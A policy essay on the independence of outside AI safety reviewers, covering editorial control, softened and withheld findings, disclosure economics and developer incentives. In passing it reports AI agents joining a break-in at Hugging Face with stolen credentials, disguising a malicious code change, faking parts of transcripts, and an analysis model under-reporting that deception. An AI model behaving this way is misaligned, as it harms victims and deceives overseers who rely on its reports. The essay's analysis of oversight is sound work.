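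In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They say this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. Their concern serves the public as well as themselves, because the public would also lose if companies stopped letting investigators in. But if every investigator reasons this way, every report will be a little milder than its writers think it should be, and readers will gradually get used to the milder tone.

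The AI agents that did much of the analysis may also have softened the findings. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent label. The analysis agent did not clearly report that this was malicious and deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed the problem in that case, but they worry that other summaries were too charitable. Reviewers who need AI to read millions of words could reduce this risk by using a model from a developer they aren't reviewing, if security rules allow it.

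### The dispute over editorial control

Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 18 September, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which set out what independence would require. They wanted evaluators to keep full editorial control, disclose conflicts of interest and refuse any reward that depended on their findings. They also said developers should not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and should bring in several organisations and let them tell the public where their conclusions differed.

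The letter later passed 200 signatures, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's. But Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Faculty, did not fit the letter well. Faculty is an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, which, as NPR noted, also works with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. Faculty's staff may be honest, but their parent company could lose money if they offend Anthropic.

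OpenAI published its own principles for assessors on 22 September, which give a developer time to fix problems before the findings come out, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The delay makes sense for a flaw that an attacker could use, and software companies commonly get one before researchers disclose a vulnerability. It makes much less sense for a finding that a safety committee never met, since publishing that would not help an attacker.

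In October, Reuters reported that the companies had privately been asking for more than this. Two people familiar with the talks said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

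Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

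Neither reply fully contradicts the story. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. It could justify checking a new firm's work for accidental leaks, but a right to redact would be enough for that, without approval of the conclusions. OpenAI's reply describes a looser arrangement than one it had used that summer. METR (2026) disclosed in a note on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the note. OpenAI may have changed its policy between June and October, which would be an improvement.

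The terms that OpenAI agreed with evaluators did become more favourable to them over the year.

| Work at OpenAI | What OpenAI could or can change | What the evaluators can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Review and approval of the whole post | That this review took place |
| Wijk and colleagues, August | Redaction of non-public information | General scope and terms; whether important redactions remain unexplained |
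| Apollo Research, agreed in November | Requests to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Transluce, agreed in November | Requests to redact non-public information; no public results on internal-only models | What access it asked for and didn't get; whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

By November, these evaluators had gained control over their conclusions but not over which evidence they could publish. Without that evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluators' reputation. METR's heavily redacted November report on Anthropic has the same weakness.

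Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week, and the logs were unclear, OpenAI could keep this out of the report by declining to confirm it. The rule protects OpenAI from having office rumours published, and Apollo can still tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.

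OpenAI also kept much control over scope. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, pointed out a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed in October. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for each member of its on-site team, but it will report publicly on any access OpenAI refuses.

### Restraint without a request

Reviewers may hold back even when no contract or threat makes them do so. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, "explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return for access.

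A disclosure form can't do much to stop a developer from using future access to influence a current evaluation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1 has no way to deal with this problem. In his example, an evaluator's sister works at the developer and, during the review, offers him a job at four times his salary. The evaluator worries that he will lose both the job and the next invitation if his report is anything short of glowing. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1's employment check would miss this because it doesn't cover pending offers.

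He goes further and calls such evaluations captured. His example shows why an evaluator might soften a finding, but it doesn't show that any evaluator has. There is also some evidence against his view. Anthropic gave METR its highest level of access five months after METR published its criticism of the company's risk report. The criticism evidently didn't end that relationship, but nobody can count the criticisms that evaluators decided not to make.

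### What an "adequate" verdict is worth

Softening findings makes an "adequate" rating less reliable. Suppose reviewers examine 100 safety frameworks and find a serious gap in 40. They rate the 60 sound frameworks "adequate", but they also publish half of the 40 flawed ones as "adequate" and the other half as "inadequate". Of the 80 frameworks rated "adequate", 20 would have a serious gap.

Readers then see 80 "adequate" verdicts, of which 60 are true, so the label is right 75% of the time. The label is still informative, because without any review readers would have had to assume a 60% chance that a framework was sound. If the reviewers had been honest, readers could have relied on the label completely.

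In general, if g is the share of frameworks with a serious gap and s is the share of those that reviewers publish as adequate, then:

chance that an "adequate" verdict is true = (1 − g) / (1 − g + g × s)

With g at 40%, the result depends on s as follows.

| Share of serious gaps published as "adequate" | "Adequate" verdicts | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100% |
| 10% | 64 | 94% |
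| 25% | 70 | 86% |
| 50% | 80 | 75% |
| All | 100 | 60% |

If only 10% of frameworks had serious gaps and reviewers softened half of those findings, the label would still be right about 95% of the time. Softening makes the label least reliable when serious gaps are common, which is also when people most need the reviews.

Softened findings can raise insurance premiums for developers with sound frameworks. Suppose reviewers rate 80 developers "adequate", but 20 of them have a serious gap that costs an insurer $10 million a year each in expected claims. The other 60 have sound frameworks and cost it nothing. The insurer can't tell the two groups apart, so it spreads the $200 million cost over all 80 and charges each $2.5 million. The 60 sound developers together pay $150 million for risks they don't create, and the other 20 save the same amount. A developer that expects to pass honestly therefore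 has a financial reason to want strict reviewers, even for its competitors.

The example assumes that reviewers find every serious gap and never invent one. Real reviewers will miss some, which makes "adequate" even less reliable. Readers also don't know how often reviewers soften their findings, so they can't tell which row of the table applies.

Readers can still learn from softened findings because companies mostly press for more favourable ones. All 20 "inadequate" verdicts in the example are true, because no company lobbies for a worse result. The same reasoning applies to single sentences. OpenAI could comment on the Hugging Face report and redact parts of it, yet Wijk and colleagues still reported that agents joined the attack while recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks, and that agents had faked parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. Readers can trust these statements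 more than a reassuring one that passed through the same process. Other motives can still distort unfavourable findings, since a rival may exaggerate a problem and an evaluator may attract attention or donations with an alarming result.

### Which remedies would help

If OpenAI thinks a finding is unfair, a published right of reply lets it explain why next to the finding, so the reviewers don't have to negotiate over wording. EU governments could have answered the Commission's groups this way in 2001. The reply should have a length limit and a deadline, or the company could use it to bury or delay the finding. A right of reply wouldn't have helped at the World Bank, where readers had no honest finding to compare with a reply.

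Marking redactions helps readers if the marks are informative enough. Suppose reviewers had to add a note to any of the 80 "adequate" verdicts whenever a redaction or requested edit affected what readers can conclude. The note appears on 15 of the 20 softened reports and on 5 of the 60 honest ones, where a company had a real secret to protect. Of the 60 reports without a note, 55 are true, so an "adequate" without a note is now right 92% of the time, while one with a note is right only 25% of the time. Most sound developers get a verdict without a note, so readers have little reason to discount it.

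A note that only discloses that the company redacted something would be much less informative, because nearly every company has secrets. If such a note appeared on 15 of the 20 softened reports and 45 of the 60 honest ones, "adequate" would be right 75% of the time with or without it, so readers would learn nothing from the note. The statement at the top of the Hugging Face report is more useful because it covers whether the missing material was important to the conclusions.

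Reviewers can also publish a statement of who could influence the report. It should cover who set the scope, who picked the evidence, who saw the draft, who could insist on changes and who paid. Wijk and colleagues disclosed most of this, including about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. The statement doesn't prevent softening, but it lets readers tell whether the company could only comment on the report or had to approve it. Developers should have to agree to the statement before the work starts, so that they can't later remove the description of their own powers.

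The remaining remedy is to give a full version to a trusted third party, who can compare it with the public one. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also bring it disputes over redactions. The committee could press OpenAI to fix a problem that the public never hears about. But it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so it isn't the neutral party an outside reader would choose. A government institute or the review body would be better placed to tell the public that a published version was misleading.

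The third party wouldn't have to check every report. In the example, if it read the full versions of 20 of the 80 "adequate" reports, chosen at random, it would find about five softened ones. The chance of finding none is roughly one in 800. It could then publish the rate of softening without revealing any company's secrets, and readers would know how much to discount the "adequate" label. Reviewers and companies would also know that someone might read both versions.

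Comparing the two versions of a review won't reveal a criticism that the reviewer left out of the full version, because the two would match. Fixed terms would reduce the temptation to leave criticisms out. If a developer had to give a reviewer access for two years, it could not withdraw access in the second year over a harsh finding published in the first. Having several teams examine the same evidence separately would also help, because a reviewer who left out a serious problem would risk another team publishing it.

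## Withheld results and what silence tells the public

Readers can at least question a softened finding, but a withheld evaluation, whether a finding or a rating, never reaches the people who need it. They may still learn something from its absence. If a developer advertised its good reviews for two years and then published nothing, customers might reasonably suspect that the third review went badly.

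### How silence can become bad news

Two economists worked out when this suspicion is justified. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number of apples in a box but may say as little as they like. With seven apples in the box, the seller would earn more by promising "at least seven" than "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" can therefore conclude that there are exactly six, and a buyer who hears nothing can conclude that the box is empty. The seller then does best by giving the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who chooses which facts about a product to show a customer.

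Economists now call this process unravelling. Suppose reviewers give five developers scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and each can publish its score for free. Customers know the five scores but not which developer got which, so they value every silent developer at the average score of those still silent.

| Still silent | Value of a silent developer | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
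| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | Nobody |

Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers know exactly how bad it is.

Now suppose that publishing reduces a developer's benefit by the equivalent of 15 points, perhaps because its staff have to prepare a version without trade secrets. The developers at 90 and 70 would get 75 and 55 by publishing, which is better than the 50 they would get by staying silent. The developer at 50 would get 35, which is better than 30. But the developer at 30 would get 15 by publishing and 20 by staying silent, so it stays silent. The developer at 10 does too, and customers now value it at twice its real score.

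Developers may also disclose more at the same cost. If customers assumed from the start that only a developer at 10 would keep quiet, the developer at 30 would publish, because it would be left with 15 rather than 10. More suspicious customers can therefore get developers to disclose more without any change in the rules.

### Why silence is often ambiguous

Small changes to the example make silence much less informative.

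| What customers face | Who stays silent | Value of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free | 10 | 10 |
| Publishing costs 15 | 10 and 30 | 20 |
| Publishing is free, but the developer at 90 has a real secret to protect | 10, 30 and 90 | 43 |
| Publishing is free, but customers don't know which half of the developers had a review | 10 and 30, and everyone without a review | 41 |
| Customers assume that any silent developer is about a 40 | 10 and 30 | 40 |

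When a single excellent developer has a good reason to withhold its results, two poor developers can withhold theirs without being identified as poor. Customers can't tell the three apart, so they value each at 43.

The figure of 41 assumes ten developers, two at each score, with reviewers examining one from each pair. The five unreviewed developers average 50, and the reviewed developers that scored 10 and 30 can pass as unreviewed by withholding their results. Milgrom's result requires buyers who can tell when the salesman is withholding something. The public often can't tell this with AI reviews, because people outside the company may not know that a review took place and so won't ask for it.

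Unravelling also requires claims that are easy to check. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can verify, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, which is too vague to test. A developer's claim to lead the industry on safety is more like the doctor's claim, but an outside reviewer's rating is easier to verify. Grossman also shows that a warranty can reveal quality that is hard to prove. For example, a carmaker can promise to pay if a car breaks down, and buyers can infer that the car is less reliable if the carmaker refuses. An AI developer could offer a warranty against ordinary faults, but one against a catastrophe would be worth little, because the damage could exceed everything the company owns.

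Readers also have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the customer can take in only a few facts, and the salesman shows the most favourable ones. A developer with 40 test results can put its best five in the announcement. A careful reader should assume that the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five, but most people would probably remember only the five.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in the laboratory whether people are suspicious enough of silence. A sender learns a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reveals it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number and earns more for an accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a high guess, whatever the number is. If unravelling worked, every sender with a 2 or more would reveal it, and receivers would guess 1 whenever they heard nothing.

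Senders revealed high numbers but often hid low ones. Jin and colleagues also asked people what they expected the other side to do. Senders who expected generous guesses tended to withhold more, and on average the senders' expectations were accurate. The receivers' guesses matched their stated beliefs, so many seem to have misjudged what silence meant rather than chosen to be kind. This happened when receivers did not get repeated feedback on how their guesses had turned out.

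The experiment was simpler than real life, and the stakes were low. But its receivers knew that the sender had a number and was choosing whether to show it, while the public usually doesn't know that an AI company has a review result to withhold. Withheld reviews also rarely come out later, so the public gets very little feedback. Insurers and specialist journalists might do better, because they see many companies and have a reason to keep track. Policymakers should help customers to "understand the sound of silence", according to a column on VoxEU. For AI reviews, they could simply publish a list of developers, with "review completed, result not released" next to those that withheld their results.

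### Why a reviewer may choose to reveal little

Reviewers, like developers, can have a reason to keep results vague. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, studied a certifier that learns a seller's quality and decides how much to tell buyers. He found that, in some markets, a certifier without competitors does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and that it can still keep much of the money certification generates.

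Suppose a single certifier charges all five developers the same fee, and readers assume any developer without a certificate would score 10. If the certifier gives all five the same certificate, readers value each developer at the average score of 50. Each would pay up to 40 to be valued at 50 instead of 10, so the certifier can collect 200. If it published exact scores instead, no developer would pay more than the difference between its own score and 10. A fee of 40 would then attract only the developers at 50, 70 and 90 and bring in 120, and no other single fee would bring in more. The certifier therefore earns the most by issuing identical certificates, which give readers no information about how the developers differ.

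This is a reason to be careful about a single body such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which may have no competitors. A non-profit wouldn't necessarily try to maximise its income, but it would still want to keep its members, and a certificate that every member can get would help it do so. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but that seems less likely if developers can choose a lenient certifier, as factory owners in Gujarat could before the experiment there.

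An uninformative certifier may still be better than none. *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality* (Albano and Lizzeri, 2001) finds that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their products, though quality stays lower than it would if buyers had full information.

There is also a more public-spirited reason to use broad grades: a voluntary scheme may need them to attract middling participants. According to *Coarse Grades*, certifiers that award a pass or fail typically keep the exact test results confidential. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory label on large appliances gives the exact figures. In the example with a publishing cost of 15, suppose reviewers combine the scores of 30 and 50 into one grade. Readers value that grade at 40, so the developer at 30 would be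 left with 25 and would now take part. Readers can no longer tell 30 from 50, but they can identify the developer at 10.

### Assessments that governments kept secret

The best-documented cases of unpublished AI assessments from 2025 and 2026 involve governments, but this doesn't mean that developers withhold less. If a developer and its reviewer both keep to a confidentiality agreement, outsiders have nothing to document. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence whether and when assessments based on non-public information are published, usually through contracts that the public can't see.

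In an early case, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI, held an exercise in autumn 2024 in which outsiders tried to make AI systems misbehave. They wrote a report on the weaknesses they found. One participant disclosed in *unofficial publication* (2025) that NIST never released the report, and hinted at the reason by noting that it was January 2025, the month President Trump took office.

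Nobody has confirmed why the results were withheld. The Decoder reported that one anonymous participant suspected political resistance to topics such as diversity. Another theory was that the government's priorities had changed. A former NIST employee said releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests that the change of government may not be the whole explanation. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The new administration called for this kind of testing in its July 2025 AI plan, so it evidently did not object to the method.

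CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk. In June, administration officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter, who said some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a growing debate in Washington about who should oversee such assessments. CAISI kept evaluating models internally, so it was producing results the public couldn't see.

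The halt was supposed to last while officials put the order into effect. On 8 November, five months later, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader.

Officials also made it harder to find out which companies CAISI was working with. In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Hindustan Times, the White House told CAISI to take down an announcement about working with the same three companies.

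The executive order asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework for testing them by early August but kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's Sam Altman volunteered that his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

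Altman's remark shows how little readers can infer from silence under these rules. In the example with the five developers, a company with a good result would publish it. But outsiders don't know whether the confidential framework allows that, so they can't tell whether OpenAI had a bad result, was not allowed to share a good one, or saw no benefit in sharing it. The same is true of CAISI. When an institute stops publishing all its results, good and bad alike, readers can't infer anything about a particular model from its silence.

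The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for information about the framework. In September the government released 132 pages of records, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government later refused to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

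The government has a good reason to withhold some details, since an account of how a model broke into a hardened system would help anyone who wanted to repeat the attack. An opinion piece, Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, accepts this but argues that it doesn't justify hiding which models the framework covers or what criteria they have to meet. Without that information, people may suspect that a company got approval through political connections, or failed because it had none. The argument is persuasive because the criteria would be of little use to an attacker.

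### When confidentiality helps

An engineer who skipped a step in a safety test has reason to keep quiet if the admission will be published under the company's name, just as an EU government does when it expects a public ranking. But the engineer might tell a reviewer in private. Companies can also share confidential findings with one another, as nuclear operators do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

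Confidentiality may also give reviewers better access. In 2025 OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards, models without the usual protections, and internal policy guidance, according to the company's own account in CyberScoop. Developers would be very unlikely to share such material if the institute had to publish everything it received. But the findings didn't necessarily have to remain secret, because a reviewer can publish its conclusions without revealing the material it was given.

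Aviation publishes lessons from mistakes while protecting the people who report them. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise people for unintentional violations that they report promptly. Removing names would protect frontier AI developers less, because there are only a handful of them and anyone in the field could recognise one from a description of its training run.

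The best argument against confidentiality is that the people who would suffer in an accident need the findings to protect themselves. Without them, they don't know to switch to another product, vote for stricter rules or ask why a known problem remains. Secrecy also protects bad reviewers, since outsiders can't find errors in work they haven't seen. And confidentiality may not produce the promised candour, because engineers may worry most about their own management, which still hears what the reviewers found.

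The case for publication is clearly stronger for reviews of adequacy, because reviewers work mainly from a safety framework that the company has already published. They need few admissions from the company and can explain most of their reasoning without revealing secrets.

Compliance is harder to report on because reviewers depend on interviews and internal records. They should publish whether the company kept each commitment but leave out who told them. If a safety committee never met before a release, the public needs to know that, but not who admitted it. In a small team, colleagues may still guess the source, so reviewers should look for a document that supports the same finding.

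Security weaknesses are the strongest case for temporary secrecy, since the company needs time to fix a flaw before attackers learn about it. But a company without a deadline may never fix it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. Some weaknesses in a data centre would take longer to repair, so reviewers would need to be able to extend the deadline, preferably with the approval of someone outside the company.

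### Rules for publishing results

Four publication rules would make silence easier to interpret, and a review body could combine them.

| Rule | What the public learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A public register of reviews begun | Who is reviewing which developer, since when, and which reviews have no published result | Nobody has to publish the result |
| Publication by default after a delay | The findings, apart from a few exceptions | The findings may arrive too late, and the exceptions may grow |
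| A public rating with a confidential report | The verdict | Readers can't check the reasons |
| Notice when a developer withdraws | Who left, when, and at what stage | The stated reason may be incomplete |

A register is cheap and reveals almost no secrets. With one, customers in the example would know which five of the ten developers had been reviewed. If publishing were free, the reviewed developer that scored 30 would publish its score, and the one that scored 10 would be the only reviewed developer not to publish. The public would no longer value either of them at 41.

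Medicine has used this approach since 2005, when leading journals began publishing clinical trials only if researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. A drug company can still withhold a disappointing trial, but others can see that the trial began and ask what happened. Many registered trials still report late or not at all, so a register works best when someone is responsible for chasing missing results.

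When publication is the default, a reviewer's findings come out on a fixed date unless the developer shows that publishing a particular passage would do harm. Otherwise, the reviewer has to ask the developer for permission, and the developer can refuse simply by not replying. The delay before publication has to suit the finding. Ninety days may be reasonable for a security flaw, but in that time a company could release a model and start replacing it. If the review concerns whether the company finished its tests before release, the verdict should come out by the release date, even if some of the details have to wait.

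A public rating with a confidential report suits findings that would remain dangerous for a long time. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could publish a summary or redacted version and give the full report to the company's board, its executives and, in some cases, regulators. But none of these readers has to tell the public if the company does nothing. The review body could partly make up for this by publishing how many serious findings remain open and how long each has been open, without describing them.

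Reviews also need a rule for withdrawal, because otherwise a company that dislikes a draft can leave and claim that the review was never finished. The notice of withdrawal should give the stage the review had reached, since a developer that leaves before handing over any evidence may have left because its budget changed, while one that leaves two days after reading the draft has probably seen something it doesn't want published. Reviewers should therefore be free to publish what they had found by the time the developer left.

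Withdrawal from outside testing isn't always a bad sign. In September 2026, the public learned from press reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that, according to Politico's sources, the White House had asked the companies to wait until American authorities had tested the models. Neither company replied to ITPro's request for confirmation. Anthropic had earlier decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute, whose director wrote to a parliamentary committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to that model.

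If the reports are right, readers can learn something about relations between two governments from the institute's lack of results, but very little about whether the models are safe. They would have known this without a leak to Politico or a letter to Parliament if each company had published a short notice giving the date and the reason.

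## What makes developers join a review and act on it

Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos 5.1 from Britain's AI Security Institute because no law required it to take part. A voluntary review works only if developers have some other reason to let reviewers in and fix the problems reviewers find. Insurers, regulators and clients gave companies such reasons in nuclear power and accounting, but most of the equivalent reasons for AI developers are still predictions.

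### Reputation and staff

A poor rating might embarrass a developer into fixing a problem. Wildeford argues in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that companies take such embarrassment seriously, but only while governments and the public are paying attention. AI Safety Index scores show little sign of this effect so far. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic's score barely changed, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rose by about a fifth of a grade point, and xAI's fell by nearly half after two poor results.

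Staff may have more influence than the public, because good AI researchers are scarce and can easily find another job. But a commitment that Google's staff won in 2018 didn't last. After employees protested against a military project that year, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and in 2025 it dropped the promise, citing competition and a more complicated world.

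OpenAI's employees had less success. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that the company ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A published review might have helped those employees, since managers plausibly find it harder to dismiss a warning that outsiders have confirmed, but nobody has tested this.

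### Customers, insurers and investors

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that developers rely heavily on their reputation with customers who answer to their own regulators, so an official certificate could matter more to developers than a fine. A bank that uses AI to automate office work, for example, must answer to its regulator when something goes wrong. If the bank bought only certified systems, a developer that failed a review would lose the contract, and its sales staff would press the engineers to fix the problem. Ball gives no sales data to support this. The nearest evidence comes from audit firms that received bad reviews, which lost some clients but kept most. Governments could also require a minimum rating in their contracts, though a government that badly wanted a particular model might waive the requirement.

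An insurer could charge a poorly rated developer more, as the nuclear operators' insurer does with its members, but only if it can estimate its losses. Ball writes that in the United States in the 1980s, insurers couldn't predict what courts would award. Makers of vaccines, aircraft and sports equipment struggled to afford insurance, and some couldn't get any. Insurers have few past claims from which to estimate the losses from severe AI accidents. If they refused to cover such accidents at any price, a better rating wouldn't get a developer a lower premium for that cover.

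Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. This shows that the company thought investors should know about the risk, but not that they would pay less for shares in a badly rated developer. A listing does make false statements more expensive, because investors can sue a company that misled them. A chief executive who plans to tell shareholders that the company follows its safety framework therefore has a good reason to check first whether it does.

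### Liability

A voluntary promise can gradually gain legal force. Wildeford explains that someone suing a developer for negligence has to show that it took less than reasonable care, and courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. Once most developers test for biological risks before a release, one that skips the tests is easier to sue. A poor rating would further help the claimant, because the developer could no longer say it didn't know about the gap.

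For the same reason, a company's lawyers may advise it not to invite reviewers at all. A partial solution is to extend rules that limit how authorities can use information against a company that volunteered it. An Australian parliamentary committee recommended this in October 2026, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Limiting how private claimants use the information might require a separate rule, and a rule that is too broad would let a company escape responsibility by confessing.

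There is little AI case law to show how strong this pressure is. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The claimants argue that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Other developers could learn a great deal from a judgment, but most American injury cases end in dismissal or settlement, as Ball points out, so the court may never decide what a careful developer should have done.

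### The threat of law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves to persuade legislators not to. The threat of legislation grew in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the new Democratic majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. But President Trump opposes federal AI legislation, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. In the House that is 290 votes if every member votes, so Democrats would need a good number of Republicans.

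The White House has also worked against state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader that a bill requiring developers to publish safety plans was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee with no votes against it, but died in the Senate. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then won a Senate seat and plans to try again.

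Governments can also hurt a developer without any new law. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) describes how an export control order in June effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials who had not been involved in earlier safety evaluations. The government eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed.

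A developer that watched this might strengthen its safeguards. It might also let as few outsiders as possible look for weaknesses, since it could lose all its customers over a single finding. Developers are more likely to respond by improving safety if they know in advance what the government would accept.

### How far developers kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight promises at the White House, including to test models before release, protect the weights of unreleased models and develop ways to mark AI-made content. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen against a detailed rubric. OpenAI did best with 83%, but the average company got only about half the marks. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies got zero.

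Wang and colleagues scored companies on what they had disclosed, so a company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets no marks for doing so. Companies have a good reason not to disclose how their security works, because the details could help thieves. Real compliance is therefore probably better than the scores, especially on security. Reviewers with access to the companies could find out how large the difference is.

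The promise developers made in Seoul was easier to check, because each only had to publish a safety framework by February 2025. But in December 2025, METR counted frameworks from only 12 of the 20 signatories.

Anthropic made a more demanding promise. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't make its models safe enough. In February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause alone. Anthropic said that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace, that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the strictest safeguards by itself. It also cited a political climate hostile to regulation. In return, it promised more disclosure, including the regular risk reports that METR now reviews.

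One reviewer for the AI Safety Index thought the retreat had damaged safety frameworks throughout the industry. A year before the retreat, Wildeford had warned that companies often make bold commitments under public scrutiny and withdraw them when the market changes. Critics can add that Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, so a promise to pause that lapses because rivals carry on fails in the situation it was written for.

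Anthropic may well be right that stopping on its own would have done little to reduce the world's risk. But its critics are right that the episode is a reason for caution about relying on developers' promises. Anthropic has opened itself to review more than most developers have, and it still dropped its most demanding commitment when the drawbacks of keeping it looked too great.

### Better compliance by promising less

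A developer can improve its compliance rating without changing its practices. Suppose its framework contains ten commitments and reviewers find that it kept seven, a rating of 70%. If the developer then deletes the three it broke and continues to keep the other seven, it scores 100% the next year.

A shared benchmark exposes the trick. If the benchmark lists 14 practices, including the seven the developer follows, it scores 50% in both years.

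California's SB 53 may strengthen the temptation to make vague promises. The state can seek up to $1 million if a large developer fails to follow its own framework, so a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one doesn't. But a developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't delete a promise unnoticed.

A review body could list every deleted or weakened commitment next to the compliance rating and keep checking the old commitments for another year. It should allow for changes made for good reasons, since a developer may drop a test because it has found a better one. Reviewers would then have to judge the replacement's adequacy, meaning whether it protects people at least as well as the original.

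### Developers that refuse

Meta has joined some voluntary schemes and rejected others. In July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. Meta also has not signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, and doesn't appear to want to join the standards authority three of its competitors are planning.

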